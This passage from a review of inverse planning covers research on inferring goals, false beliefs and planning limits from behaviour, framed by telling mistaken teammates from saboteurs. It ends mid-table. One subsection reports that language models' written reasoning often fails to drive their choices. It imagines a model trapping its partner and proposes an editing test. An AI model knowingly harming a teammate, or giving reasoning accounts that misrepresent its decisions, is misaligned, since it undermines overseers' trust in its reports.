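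They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The internal model that best explained their choices was a slower version of the game. Assistance based on this model significantly raised the success rate and lowered the crash rate (p < 0.0001 for both). Without assistance, players' average agreement that they understood how to complete the task was 6.4 out of 7, but their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions was only 2.8. With assistance, the second rating rose to 5.3.

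Those ratings fit the idea that the players had the right goal and the wrong world model, but the evidence about their beliefs is indirect. Reddy and colleagues can't observe what a player believes, so they treat the success of the assistance as evidence that they inferred the belief correctly. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reflexes, whatever they believed about gravity. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real physics and plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort, in which case the players still weren't trying to crash.

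An observer who is worried about sabotage can't simply use the method, because it requires tasks on which the person's goal is known. If he assumes that a saboteur wants the team to succeed and fits her internal dynamics to her actions, the program will search for beliefs under which those actions would have helped. He would then mistake a saboteur who turns up the heat to ruin the soup for a cook who misunderstands the dial.

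### Inferring beliefs and desires together

When the goal is in doubt, the observer has to infer both the belief and the goal from the same actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) left this problem for later work. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built a model that makes both inferences in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

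In their main example, a hungry student is looking for lunch on a campus where three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come but only two can park. He leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. An observer who assumes that he knew where everything was can explain the detour only as noise. People who watched an animation of the scene judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find that truck in the far spot, even though it never appeared.

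The model reaches the same conclusion by considering beliefs and desires in pairs:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

For each pair, it works out what the student can see from where he stands, updates his beliefs accordingly, and uses the Boltzmann formula to compute the probability of his next step. He is likely to walk past the Korean truck only if he hopes for something better around the corner, and likely to turn back only if he didn't find it.

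Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew the truth had a correlation of about zero for beliefs, as expected, but its correlation for desires also fell, to 0.72. An observer who ignores false beliefs therefore also gets worse at judging what people want, at least when measured against other people's judgments. A rival model based only on the direction of movement predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77) but was the worst of all on desires (0.62).

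The student may start out with a false belief, but in the model he can't keep it once he has seen the far spot. An observer can therefore check whether ignorance excuses what an agent does, because the excuse no longer holds once the agent has had a clear view. The model leaves out the cook who looks straight into the pot and still thinks the soup is raw. Baker and colleagues dropped five of their original 78 scenarios because no rational agent of the kind they assumed would have behaved that way. A recent descendant of the model is even more restrictive. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), people learned by watching another player in a treasure hunt, but they knew that this player was fully informed about where to find the key items.

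*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, models agents who may have false beliefs and adds a second kind of systematic error, hyperbolic discounting. Agents who discount this way give extra weight to rewards close at hand, so they can abandon plans they made from further away. In one example, a naive agent who wants to eat at a vegetarian café doesn't foresee this, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

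The longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. The walker may have taken it to avoid temptation, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The model keeps both explanations and links her belief to her desire. If she was confident that the shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, an observer can't infer from the walk how much she likes them. People asked to explain the two walks in their own words mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and their three leading explanations matched the model's in each case.

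Evans and colleagues also showed the model an agent who ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café, which is consistent with an even split. This still suggests that people do more than count choices, whereas the basic Boltzmann observer roughly just counts them when the stakes are equal.

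### What the helper knew

Unlike food trucks, teammates have wishes of their own, so an observer also has to work out what a helper knew about those wishes. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, tested whether 10-month-old babies take a helper's knowledge into account.

The babies watched a puppet show in which a lion reached through an opening in a wall four times, each time grasping the same one of two toys, for example a duck rather than a flower. Doors then blocked the openings, and two elephants took turns helping the lion. One always lifted the door to the toy the lion had grasped, and the second always lifted the door to the other toy. Afterwards an experimenter held up both elephants and recorded which one the baby reached for.

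The elephants did the same things in every version. In one, they had watched the lion choose between toys, and in another they had been offstage. In a third, they had watched, but only one toy was available, so the lion's grasping it showed no preference.

| Did the lion show a preference? | Did the elephants see it grasp the toy? | Babies who chose the elephant that gave access to the familiar toy |
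|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 24 of 30 |
| Yes | No | 14 of 30 |
| No | Yes | 14 of 30 |

Hamlin and colleagues compared these choices with an inverse planning model that extends *Help or Hinder*. The model infers the lion's preference from its grasps and assumes that each elephant does the same from what it saw. It then compares how probable the elephant's action would be if the elephant were helping, hindering or indifferent. An elephant that saw nothing is equally likely to lift either door whether it means well or badly, so its choice carries no information about its motives. The model predicted that 75%, 50% and 50% of the babies would choose the first elephant in the three versions. An alternative model, in which the elephants always know what the baby knows, predicted 75% in the second version too, and the data favoured the full model over it by 187 to 1. When the models predicted only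 whether the share would be above one half, the ratio fell to 5.8 to 1.

These elephants lacked knowledge, which is milder than having a false belief. Hamlin and colleagues noted that people sometimes do harm when they think they are helping, but left that case to later work. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* describes a follow-up with 15-month-olds. Two rabbits watched a bear choose a toy from a box, then someone moved the toy to another box. When the rabbits had seen the move, 17 of 22 infants reached for the rabbit that opened the new box. When the rabbits had not seen it, 19 of 24 reached for the one that opened the old box, preferring the rabbit that meant to help even though it opened the wrong box.

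The evidence from babies is weaker than it looks from these numbers. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), including Hamlin, report in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that 37 laboratories tested the simpler claim that infants prefer helpers to hinderers, and the results didn't support it. The researchers could not tell whether the claim was wrong or the method was at fault. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find the preference by measuring where babies looked instead of what they reached for, but it also lists five failed replications.

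Judging motive by knowledge as well as outcome follows from Bayes' rule, so the case for it doesn't depend on evidence from babies. In the two-action example with β = 2, if the observer knows that his teammate understands which action is better, each choice of B multiplies the odds of hostility by 7.4. If he knows that she has no idea which is better, a helper and a hinderer would both choose at random, so a choice of B doesn't change the odds. If he knows that she mistakenly believes B is better, a helper would pick B 88% of the time and a hinderer 12%, so each choice of B divides the odds by 7.4. Choosing B does the team the same damage in all three cases. A saboteur who mistakenly believes B is better will mostly pick A and help by accident, so an observer who looks only at outcomes will come to trust her.

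### Adding a mistaken helper to the list

Usually the observer doesn't know what his teammate believes, so he has to include a false belief among his hypotheses. Suppose he starts with a 94% probability that she is an informed helper, 5% that she is a helper who wrongly believes B is 1 point better, and 1% that she is a hinderer. The mistaken helper and the hinderer each pick B 88% of the time.

| Bs in a row | Informed helper | Mistaken helper | Hinderer | Hinderer, without the mistaken helper on the list |
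|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 68% | 27% | 5.3% | 7% |
| 2 | 22% | 65% | 13.0% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 80% | 16.0% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 83% | 16.6% | 97% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 83% | 16.7% | over 99.99% |

After three Bs, the probability that she is hostile is 16% instead of 80%. It can never exceed one in six, however many times she picks B. Each B makes it less likely that she is an informed helper, but a mistaken helper and a hinderer are equally likely to pick B, so the odds between those two stay at 5 to 1 in favor of the mistaken helper.

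The same ceiling also protects a real saboteur. If the observer acts only when hostility looks more likely than not, he will never act against someone who picks B every time, whereas an observer using the smaller model would have caught her on her third pick. He makes fewer false accusations but misses more saboteurs, and the rate of exchange between the two depends entirely on his prior.

He can at least base his prior that she is mistaken on what she had a chance to learn, as the lion and elephant model does. If the second cook was in the room when someone announced that the soup was ready, he might put the chance that she is mistaken at 0.5%. After she blocks the pot three times, the probability that she is hostile is then 57%, and further blocks can't raise it above two thirds. If she started her shift after the announcement, he might put the chance that she is mistaken at 50%, and after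 the same three blocks the probability that she is hostile is only 2%.

He can also try to correct her belief. Suppose that after three Bs, starting from the original priors, he lifts the lid and shows her that the soup is done. If she is an honest cook who now understands, she should behave like an informed helper. Her next action then either lowers the probability of hostility from 16% to 2.5%, if it is A, or raises it to 59%, if it is B. No number of Bs could have raised it that high before he showed her the soup. This test works only if she believes what she sees, and a saboteur who knows that he is testing her can step aside once.

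Her reaction may also help him work out what she wanted. In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that people could use someone's emotional response to an outcome, including one she had caused herself, to infer what she had wanted. A cook who looks into the pot and is dismayed at the orders she has held up probably wanted them to go out, unless she is faking her dismay.

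## Teammates who plan only a few steps ahead

A cook can have the right goal and accurate beliefs about the kitchen and still ruin an order by not thinking far enough ahead. If only one pot is clean and the next ticket is for peas, she may cook the peas in it and have nothing to make the soup in two tickets later. She knew that soup needs a pot, but she was planning only for the next ticket when she used it.

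*Planning depth* is how many steps ahead an agent looks before acting. A planner with depth d considers the situations she could reach in d steps and guesses how promising each one is:

Q_d(s, a) = the highest V̂(s′) among the states s′ she can reach in d steps, starting with action a

V̂ is a rule of thumb, such as the number of tickets finished or the distance left to a goal. She then chooses using the Boltzmann formula, with Q_d in place of Q. If the harm comes after step d, she can foresee it only through the rule of thumb, and a count of finished tickets does not account for clean pots.

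An observer who assumes that the teammate plans all the way ahead judges her move by the full action value Q, which includes the lost soup. He therefore thinks she must have known that using the pot for peas was a terrible move. The more the soup matters, the more hostile she looks to him, even though its importance doesn't affect her chance of making this mistake, because she never considered the soup. Short-sighted mistakes are also often irreversible, so she may get no chance to clear herself by behaving well afterwards.

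### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an observer for agents like this and called it Sequential Inverse Plan Search. Their main example is a maze in which an agent wants one of three coloured gems. Locked doors guard some of the gems, and each key opens one door and is then gone. The observer assumes that the agent works as follows:

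1. It draws a planning budget at random, which is the number of states it may examine before acting. The average in the main experiments was 38, and very short and very long searches were both unlikely.
2. It searches forward from where it stands. For each state it could examine next, it adds the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the distance remaining. It usually examines the state with the lowest total f, but not always, because it picks each one with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ sets how noisy the search is.
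3. When the budget runs out, it adopts the route to the last state it selected as its plan, even if the goal is still far off.
4. It follows this plan without further thought until the plan ends or something unexpected happens. Then it draws a new budget and searches again.

In the maze, the rough estimate of distance ignores doors, so a spot just past the first locked door looks promising even if a second door is behind it and the agent has no key left.

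In this model, the agent makes its errors when planning, whereas in the Boltzmann formula it makes them when acting. A Boltzmann agent draws new noise at every step, so it is unlikely to walk far in the wrong direction. But an agent with a bad partial plan carries it out competently and may take many purposeful steps towards a dead end.

Inferring the goal exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every plan the agent might have made, which takes too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a *particle filter*, which keeps a limited set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the program extends any plan that has run out by running the same limited search, and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the agent's new position. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, the program copies those and drops the weak ones. It can also try a new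 goal close to the agent's current position, or a new plan starting from the point where a guess went wrong, so it can recover a goal it discarded earlier. A goal's probability is the total weight of the guesses that include it.

The comparison method was Bayesian reward inference with Boltzmann agents, which has to compute action values for every goal before it can interpret any actions. One version estimated these values by sampling states from the whole environment. Another was given the test paths in advance and concentrated on the states along them, but an observer in real time wouldn't have those paths. The table shows the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

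| Task | Possible goals | Plan search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, paths seen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

The plain Boltzmann method did no better than chance in the maze and the server task because its value calculations never converged. In the small taxi world, where they did converge, it easily outperformed the others. The version that saw the paths in advance identified the goal more often than plan search in all four tasks at this late stage, although plan search was well ahead in the maze after the first quarter (74% against 44%). The timings are hard to compare because they come from different computers and programming languages,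 but plan search also examined far fewer states in the maze, about 2,100 against 250,000. The table mainly shows that assuming full planning takes a lot of computation. It is weaker evidence on whether the assumption leads to unfair judgments, because the paths were either optimal or generated by the same planning model that plan search assumes.

Plan search stayed fairly accurate when its assumptions were wrong. On paths from five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. On agents that made Boltzmann errors, it did so only 58% of the time in the maze.

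The failed plans are more informative. In one, the agent wants the blue gem and needs two more keys from the bottom of the maze, but it ignores them and spends its only key on the first door in the way. Plan search infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent turns towards that door, and still does after the key is gone. The Boltzmann observer favours the red gem, even when it has seen the path in advance. A far-sighted agent who wanted the blue gem would never spend the key on that door, so the step that reveals the goal to a human viewer counts as evidence against that goal. Once every gem is out of reach, the Boltzmann observer's probabilities stop changing.

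Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation with their average judgments was 0.89 for plan search and 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer. A larger study followed this small pilot a year later.

### The wasted key

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Alanqary, Lin, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add two more kinds of error to the short-sighted planner. The agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling "cower" in blocks stacks the letters as "cwoer". It also has a small probability at each step of doing something other than what it planned.

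Their first experiment used 16 paths through the keys-and-gems maze. Some were optimal. In others the agent took a few false steps and corrected itself, had to turn back for a key it had neglected, or used up its keys and locked itself out for good. The researchers analysed the answers of 18 people, who at several points in each video picked the gem or gems they thought the agent most likely wanted. Participants earned more money when their answers gave more probability to the true goal.

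In one of the irreversible cases, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It has one key and could collect two more. It uses its key on the first door, walks up to the second and is stuck. People named the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. The model with limited planning did the same. At that moment, the Boltzmann observer lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, which was now the only one the agent could reach without a key.

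Over all 16 paths, the full model correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 in the 2021 paper and at 0.88 in a workshop version that fitted the models differently. Both times it did better than the Boltzmann model and versions of the full model with one kind of mistake removed. The simpler models, which attribute every error to noise in the actions, did slightly better than the full model for slips of action alone, but much worse when the mistake was in the plan.

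In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The full model's correlation was 0.86 in the 2021 paper and 0.89 in the workshop version. When the agent had stacked "cwoer", people were already confident that it was trying to spell "cower", while the Boltzmann observer gave "cower" and "power" equal weight until the agent had fixed the spelling. But the Boltzmann observer did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that random noise explained those mistakes well enough because the agent could undo them in one or two moves. If they are right, the Boltzmann formula is adequate for brief, reversible errors but fails on lasting ones, which are also the most likely to get a teammate accused.

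The full model's advantage is harder to interpret because the model has more adjustable parameters than its rivals and because the researchers designed the paths to show the kinds of mistake it covers. The agent was also alone, so wasting a key hurt nobody else, and viewers only had to decide which gem it wanted.

### When the partner needed the key

In an invented two-player version of the maze, a player holds the only key that she or her partner can reach. Her partner is stuck behind a locked door and could fetch the team's gem if she unlocked it. She instead uses the key on a door that leads more directly to the gem but has a second locked door behind it. With the key used up, neither of them can reach the gem.

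Blocking the partner is now a possible goal, and it would explain the wasted key. Suppose that opening the partner's door is worth 4 points more to the team than opening the other one, that β = 2, and that the observer starts with a 1% probability of hostility. If he assumes that she plans all the way ahead, he expects a helper to waste the key about 3 times in 10,000 and a hinderer to do it almost every time. One wasted key then raises the probability of hostility to 97%.

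Now suppose he allows that 5% of players, whatever their motives, plan no further than the first door. To a short-sighted player, the direct door seems worth 1 point more to the team because it is nearer the gem, so a short-sighted helper opens it 88% of the time. After seeing the same wasted key, he now puts the probability that she is hostile at 18%.

A short-sighted saboteur makes the same misjudgment. She thinks opening the direct door would help the team, so she usually opens her partner's door instead, meaning to do harm. Deliberately wasting the key on the direct door takes foresight. If the observer already knows that a player is short-sighted, the wasted key is evidence that she isn't a saboteur.

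The key is gone, so he can't explain the mistake to her and watch what she does next, as he could with the cook who was wrong about the soup. He can instead look at how she plays when her motives aren't in question, such as in solo mazes where she keeps the gem. The table is based on the assumption that these mazes contain traps with the same stakes and that she tries to avoid them.

| What the observer has seen in solo mazes | Probability of hostility after the wasted key |
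|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% |
| She fell into one trap | 0.14% |
| She avoided one trap | 63% |
| She avoided three traps | 96% |

His opinion of her foresight now matters more than his opinion of her character. This makes him easier to fool, because a saboteur who knows how he reasons could first throw away a gem or two of her own to seem shortsighted. He can also be unfair to an honest player who usually thinks ahead but fails to do so once.

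### Estimating how far ahead someone looks

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), Jacob, Gupta and Andreas estimate agents' planning limits and goals together. They warn that an observer who doesn't account carefully for these limits may attribute differences in behaviour to differences in intention.

In one example, an agent chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out, without getting any longer, the agent goes to the blue one. No fixed preference explains both choices if the agent plans perfectly. The Boltzmann formula can't explain them either, because it depends on what each option is worth and not on how hard it is to discover. A limited search explains both. An equivalent teammate would help whenever the helpful move is obvious and stop when it takes several steps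 of thought to find, even though the move itself takes no more effort.

The method treats each agent's budget as hidden and finds the rewards and the distribution of budgets that make the observed behaviour most probable. Trying every possible budget separately could be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use planning procedures that improve their answer step by step. One run to the largest budget then also produces the answer for every smaller budget.

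Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits of different value, with planning depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. It predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new situations, against 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the planning depths almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model's reliability estimates did not differ significantly between agents that looked one step ahead and agents that looked twenty. The method still mispredicted more than half of the moves, even though the agents followed its assumptions exactly. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of what the exits were worth to the agent, so an observer who knows how far ahead someone looks can still be wrong about what she wants.

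The method's advantage nearly disappears with real people. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, and the best rival predicted 43.8%. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, all the models identified the intended colour between 83% and 84% of the time. The estimated budgets were still informative, since in chess they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move.

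Planning depth therefore varies with the situation. A player who avoids every trap in solo mazes at her own pace may look only one step ahead when her partner is shouting at her to hurry, and the 96% in the table would then be much too high. An observer should compare her play with how she has played under similar pressure.

Limited attention can also make someone look indifferent or hostile. A driver who cuts in front of a car may not have noticed it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer from an agent's actions which objects it tends to attend to, and show that the results differ systematically from those of standard reward inference. They applied the method to simulated drivers in scenarios recorded on real roads.

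Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to teams in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They describe a household robot whose human partner keeps leaving it the bulky objects to carry, either as a deliberate strategy or because the person can't lift them. Their program tests guesses about what the partner can do by simulating how the pair would behave if each guess were true, and keeps the guesses that match what happened. It then reuses the resulting list of abilities in the next task.

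The first version compared the partner's behaviour with a single planned course of action for each guess. That worked poorly on 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, who often did things differently from the planner. Comparing their behaviour with a varied set of plausible plans substantially improved the estimates. Both versions assume that the partners share a goal and know that they do, so the robot won't treat a partner who can't lift a box as lazy. But it will also treat a saboteur who refuses to lift the box as unable to, and will take on her share of the work.

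Other researchers build human limits into the partners that an AI agent trains with, so that it learns to cooperate with limited people without first diagnosing their limits. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) does this with simulated partners under cognitive and physical constraints. Agents trained this way performed as well as agents trained with two standard methods, but no better, when all were tested with the same unfamiliar partners. Those test partners were artificial, and a study with people was still under way.

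### Language models that write out plans they don't use

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so an observer might try to use that text to tell how many steps ahead a model plans. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works, using a board game in which players take turns trying to get four pieces in a row. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models. From each trace, a separate language model extracted a tree of the moves, replies and further replies the player had considered.

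Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each player's move from its tree, using two rules. The full-search rule scored the positions at the ends of the written lines of play and worked backwards, assuming the best reply at each turn. The short-sighted rule scored only the position right after the player's own move. The short-sighted rule predicted better for every model. When the two rules disagreed and one of them was right, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full-search rule 512 times. In earlier research on people playing the same game, full search predicted moves better.

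The researchers also edited the written reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When the researchers put back only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences, the decision differed from the original in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered that share by at most 2.1 percentage points. The models' choices therefore depended on their written reasoning, but very little on the analysis of later moves.

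Suppose a language model wastes the key and writes in its trace that its partner will be trapped four moves later. Given the four-in-a-row results, this is only weak evidence that it trapped its partner knowingly, because a model can write down a consequence without giving it any weight in the decision. But those results come from a single board game and from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so another model might well act on what it foresees. An observer can check, as in the editing experiment, by deleting the line about the trapped partner and letting the model choose again. If it still opens the wrong door, the line probably wasn't what led to that choice.

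## How large the error in the inferred reward can be

The invented examples so far involved a few actions and a short list of possible teammates. Other researchers have asked more generally how wrong an observer can be about what an agent wants when he has the wrong model of how it chooses. They measure this error as the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. None of their studies counts false accusations or includes a saboteur, so applying their results to hostility requires a further inference.

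### Building biases into a planner

In 2021, Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman equation, which planners use to work out how much each state is worth:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

The value of a state is the reward the agent expects from its best action there, plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. A planner starts with rough guesses for these values and applies this equation repeatedly until they settle. Changing one part of the equation produces an agent with a specific bias.

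| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one |
| Transition probabilities T | Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is |
| Transition probabilities T | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward R | Prospect bias | Is less sensitive to large gains and losses, and can weigh losses more heavily |
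| Adding R to future value | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment and not the total |
| Discounting γ | Myopia | Gives later rewards too little weight, or ignores them after a few steps |

Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength. For the illusion of control, the agent raises every probability to a power n and rescales the results to sum to 1. With n = 2, the agent treats an 80% chance of success as 94%. With n = 0.1, it treats the same chance as 53%, so it thinks it has almost no control.

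Chan and colleagues simulated their agents because they couldn't limit a human volunteer to exactly one bias. They also couldn't check an inferred reward function against what a real person wants, since finding that out requires assumptions about how people choose.

Their main test used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of two states by chance. Three of the states gave a reward when the agent left them, and each reward could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward function. His score was the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability he gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 functions as equally likely would score 4.16.

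An observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could score worse than that, as a gridworld example shows. The world is a 5 × 5 frozen lake with holes in the ice, a larger reward at the top and a smaller one at the bottom. One agent looks at most four steps ahead. Only the bottom reward is within four steps of its starting point, so it goes there. A Boltzmann agent would take that path only if the bottom reward were nearly as good as the top one or better. The observer therefore concludes that the agent doesn't much prefer the top reward, when the agent never considered it.

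Log loss is very high for confident mistakes. Giving the truth a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a loss of 9.2, so a few such cases can outweigh many good inferences. A score worse than the prior's therefore doesn't mean that the observer was usually wrong. Chan and colleagues fixed the assumed β at 10, so some of the loss may come from overconfidence, and a lower β might have reduced it.

### A known bias can reveal more than good planning

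The observer inferred the reward much better when he knew exactly which bias the agent had and how strong it was. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which he learned more than from a perfectly rational agent. Optimism was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1.

This happens because good planners with different goals often do the same thing. On the frozen lake, a rational agent makes a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing, so its path shows the nearer reward's value. Chan and colleagues prove that the gap between what the two kinds of agent reveal can be as large as possible. If one action is worth nothing and another is worth 1, 2,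 3 or more, a perfect planner always takes the second, so an observer can't tell how much it is worth. A Boltzmann agent takes the second action more often the more it is worth, so how often it does so reveals the exact value.

The driving task gave a similar result. A driver tried to merge between two slower cars while maintaining speed, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed.

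| How far ahead the driver planned | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25%, the same as guessing |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed that they valued it. Similarly, a short-sighted player's wasted key reveals her good will.

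The observer in these tests had a perfect model of the driver, which no real observer has. In many cases, though, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the Boltzmann observer. So did one who confused two kinds of myopia, assuming that the agent discounted the future steeply when it ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. This suggests that suspecting the right kind of mistake helps a lot, even without knowing its size. But each simulated agent had a single bias, in worlds much simpler than a kitchen, and real people have several at once.

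### A bound on the error, and when it fails

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) looks for a general rule for how rough a model can be and still be good enough. It describes a reward function by a set of numbers θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The observer picks the θ̃ under which his model makes the observed actions most probable. The paper measures the error in his model by the KL divergence between how the person really chooses and how the observer expects someone with the true θ to choose. In the two-action example, this is KL(q ‖ p_help).

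Their first result applies to any world with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose reward function the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

Suppose an action is any number between 0 and 1, and a person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers but also likes a range of numbers right next to 1. The range is so narrow that she rarely picks a number in it, so her overall behaviour barely differs from the model. But if the observer sees her choose 1, he concludes that θ is near 1.

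Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions the observer happened to see. The construction also needs continuous actions, so that the bias can be confined to a very narrow range of them. It doesn't work for a cook who can only block the pot or step aside.

Their second result is a guarantee. It requires both the person's true way of choosing and the observer's model to be *strongly log-concave* in θ, meaning that the log-probability of any action curves downwards as θ changes, by at least some fixed amount c. Then

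expected squared error in θ̃ ≤ (2/c) × KL

With a long enough record of behaviour, the observer settles on the best-fitting θ̃. The true θ predicts the person's actions worse than a perfect model does, and the gap is the KL divergence. No θ can predict better than a perfect model, so θ̃ can predict better than the true θ by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, a θ at distance d from θ̃ must predict worse than θ̃ by at least (c/2)d². If d is the distance from θ̃ to the true θ, then (c/2)d² can't exceed the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

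Roughly, log-concavity rules out an action that becomes less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple example of such an action in a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent go up can't tell whether θ is below 4 or above 6.

They also worked out how large the KL divergence can be for two specific biases. For a person with false beliefs about what actions do,

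KL ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ measures the largest difference between the transition probabilities she believes in and the ones the observer assumes. For a person whose discount factor is γ* when the observer assumes γ̃,

KL ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Both bounds shrink to zero as the mistake does, but they can be very loose. With the five actions, reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98 used in the paper's gridworld, the first bound is 75,000 times Δ. Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another makes Δ equal to 0.02, so the bound on the KL divergence is 1,500. By comparison, a cook who gets everything backwards in the two-action example has a KL divergence of only 1.52.

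### What the Lunar Lander data add

The formulas are so loose that the experiments are a better guide to realistic errors. Hong and colleagues simulated agents in three gridworlds with a distant goal, a safer stop on the way and patches of lava. Three moves in ten went astray. Some agents underestimated this risk and headed for the goal past the lava, while others were myopic and settled for the nearer stop. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the bias, but a small divergence in behaviour never produced a large error. The same held in Lunar Lander for simulated pilots who misjudged their thrusters and for pilots who hadn't finished learning the game.

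They then collected Lunar Lander flights from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The problem was worst in the two versions where the landing pad was off to one side. An observer who assumes near-perfect piloting could easily conclude that these players were aiming for a different spot.

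The researchers gave the observer a blend of two models, one of a near-perfect pilot and one of the human imitator. As they gradually increased the imitator model's share, the observer's estimate of the pad's location improved steadily.

This is encouraging, but the test made improvement easy. Each step moved the observer's model directly towards the one that had generated the data, while someone revising a theory of a colleague's mistakes may change it in the wrong direction. The program also pooled all 10 players into one average pilot, and the observer only had to find a landing pad, not decide whether the pilot wanted to land.

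### Which wrong assumptions do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked exactly which kinds of agent an observer can misunderstand and still get the right answer, assuming that he has unlimited data and considers every possible reward function. Under their looser standard, an answer is right if the inferred reward function has the same best courses of action as the true one. Under their stricter standard, it must also rank all other courses of action in the same order.

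| What the observer assumes | Errors he can make and still find the best courses of action | Errors he can make and still get the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | None | None |
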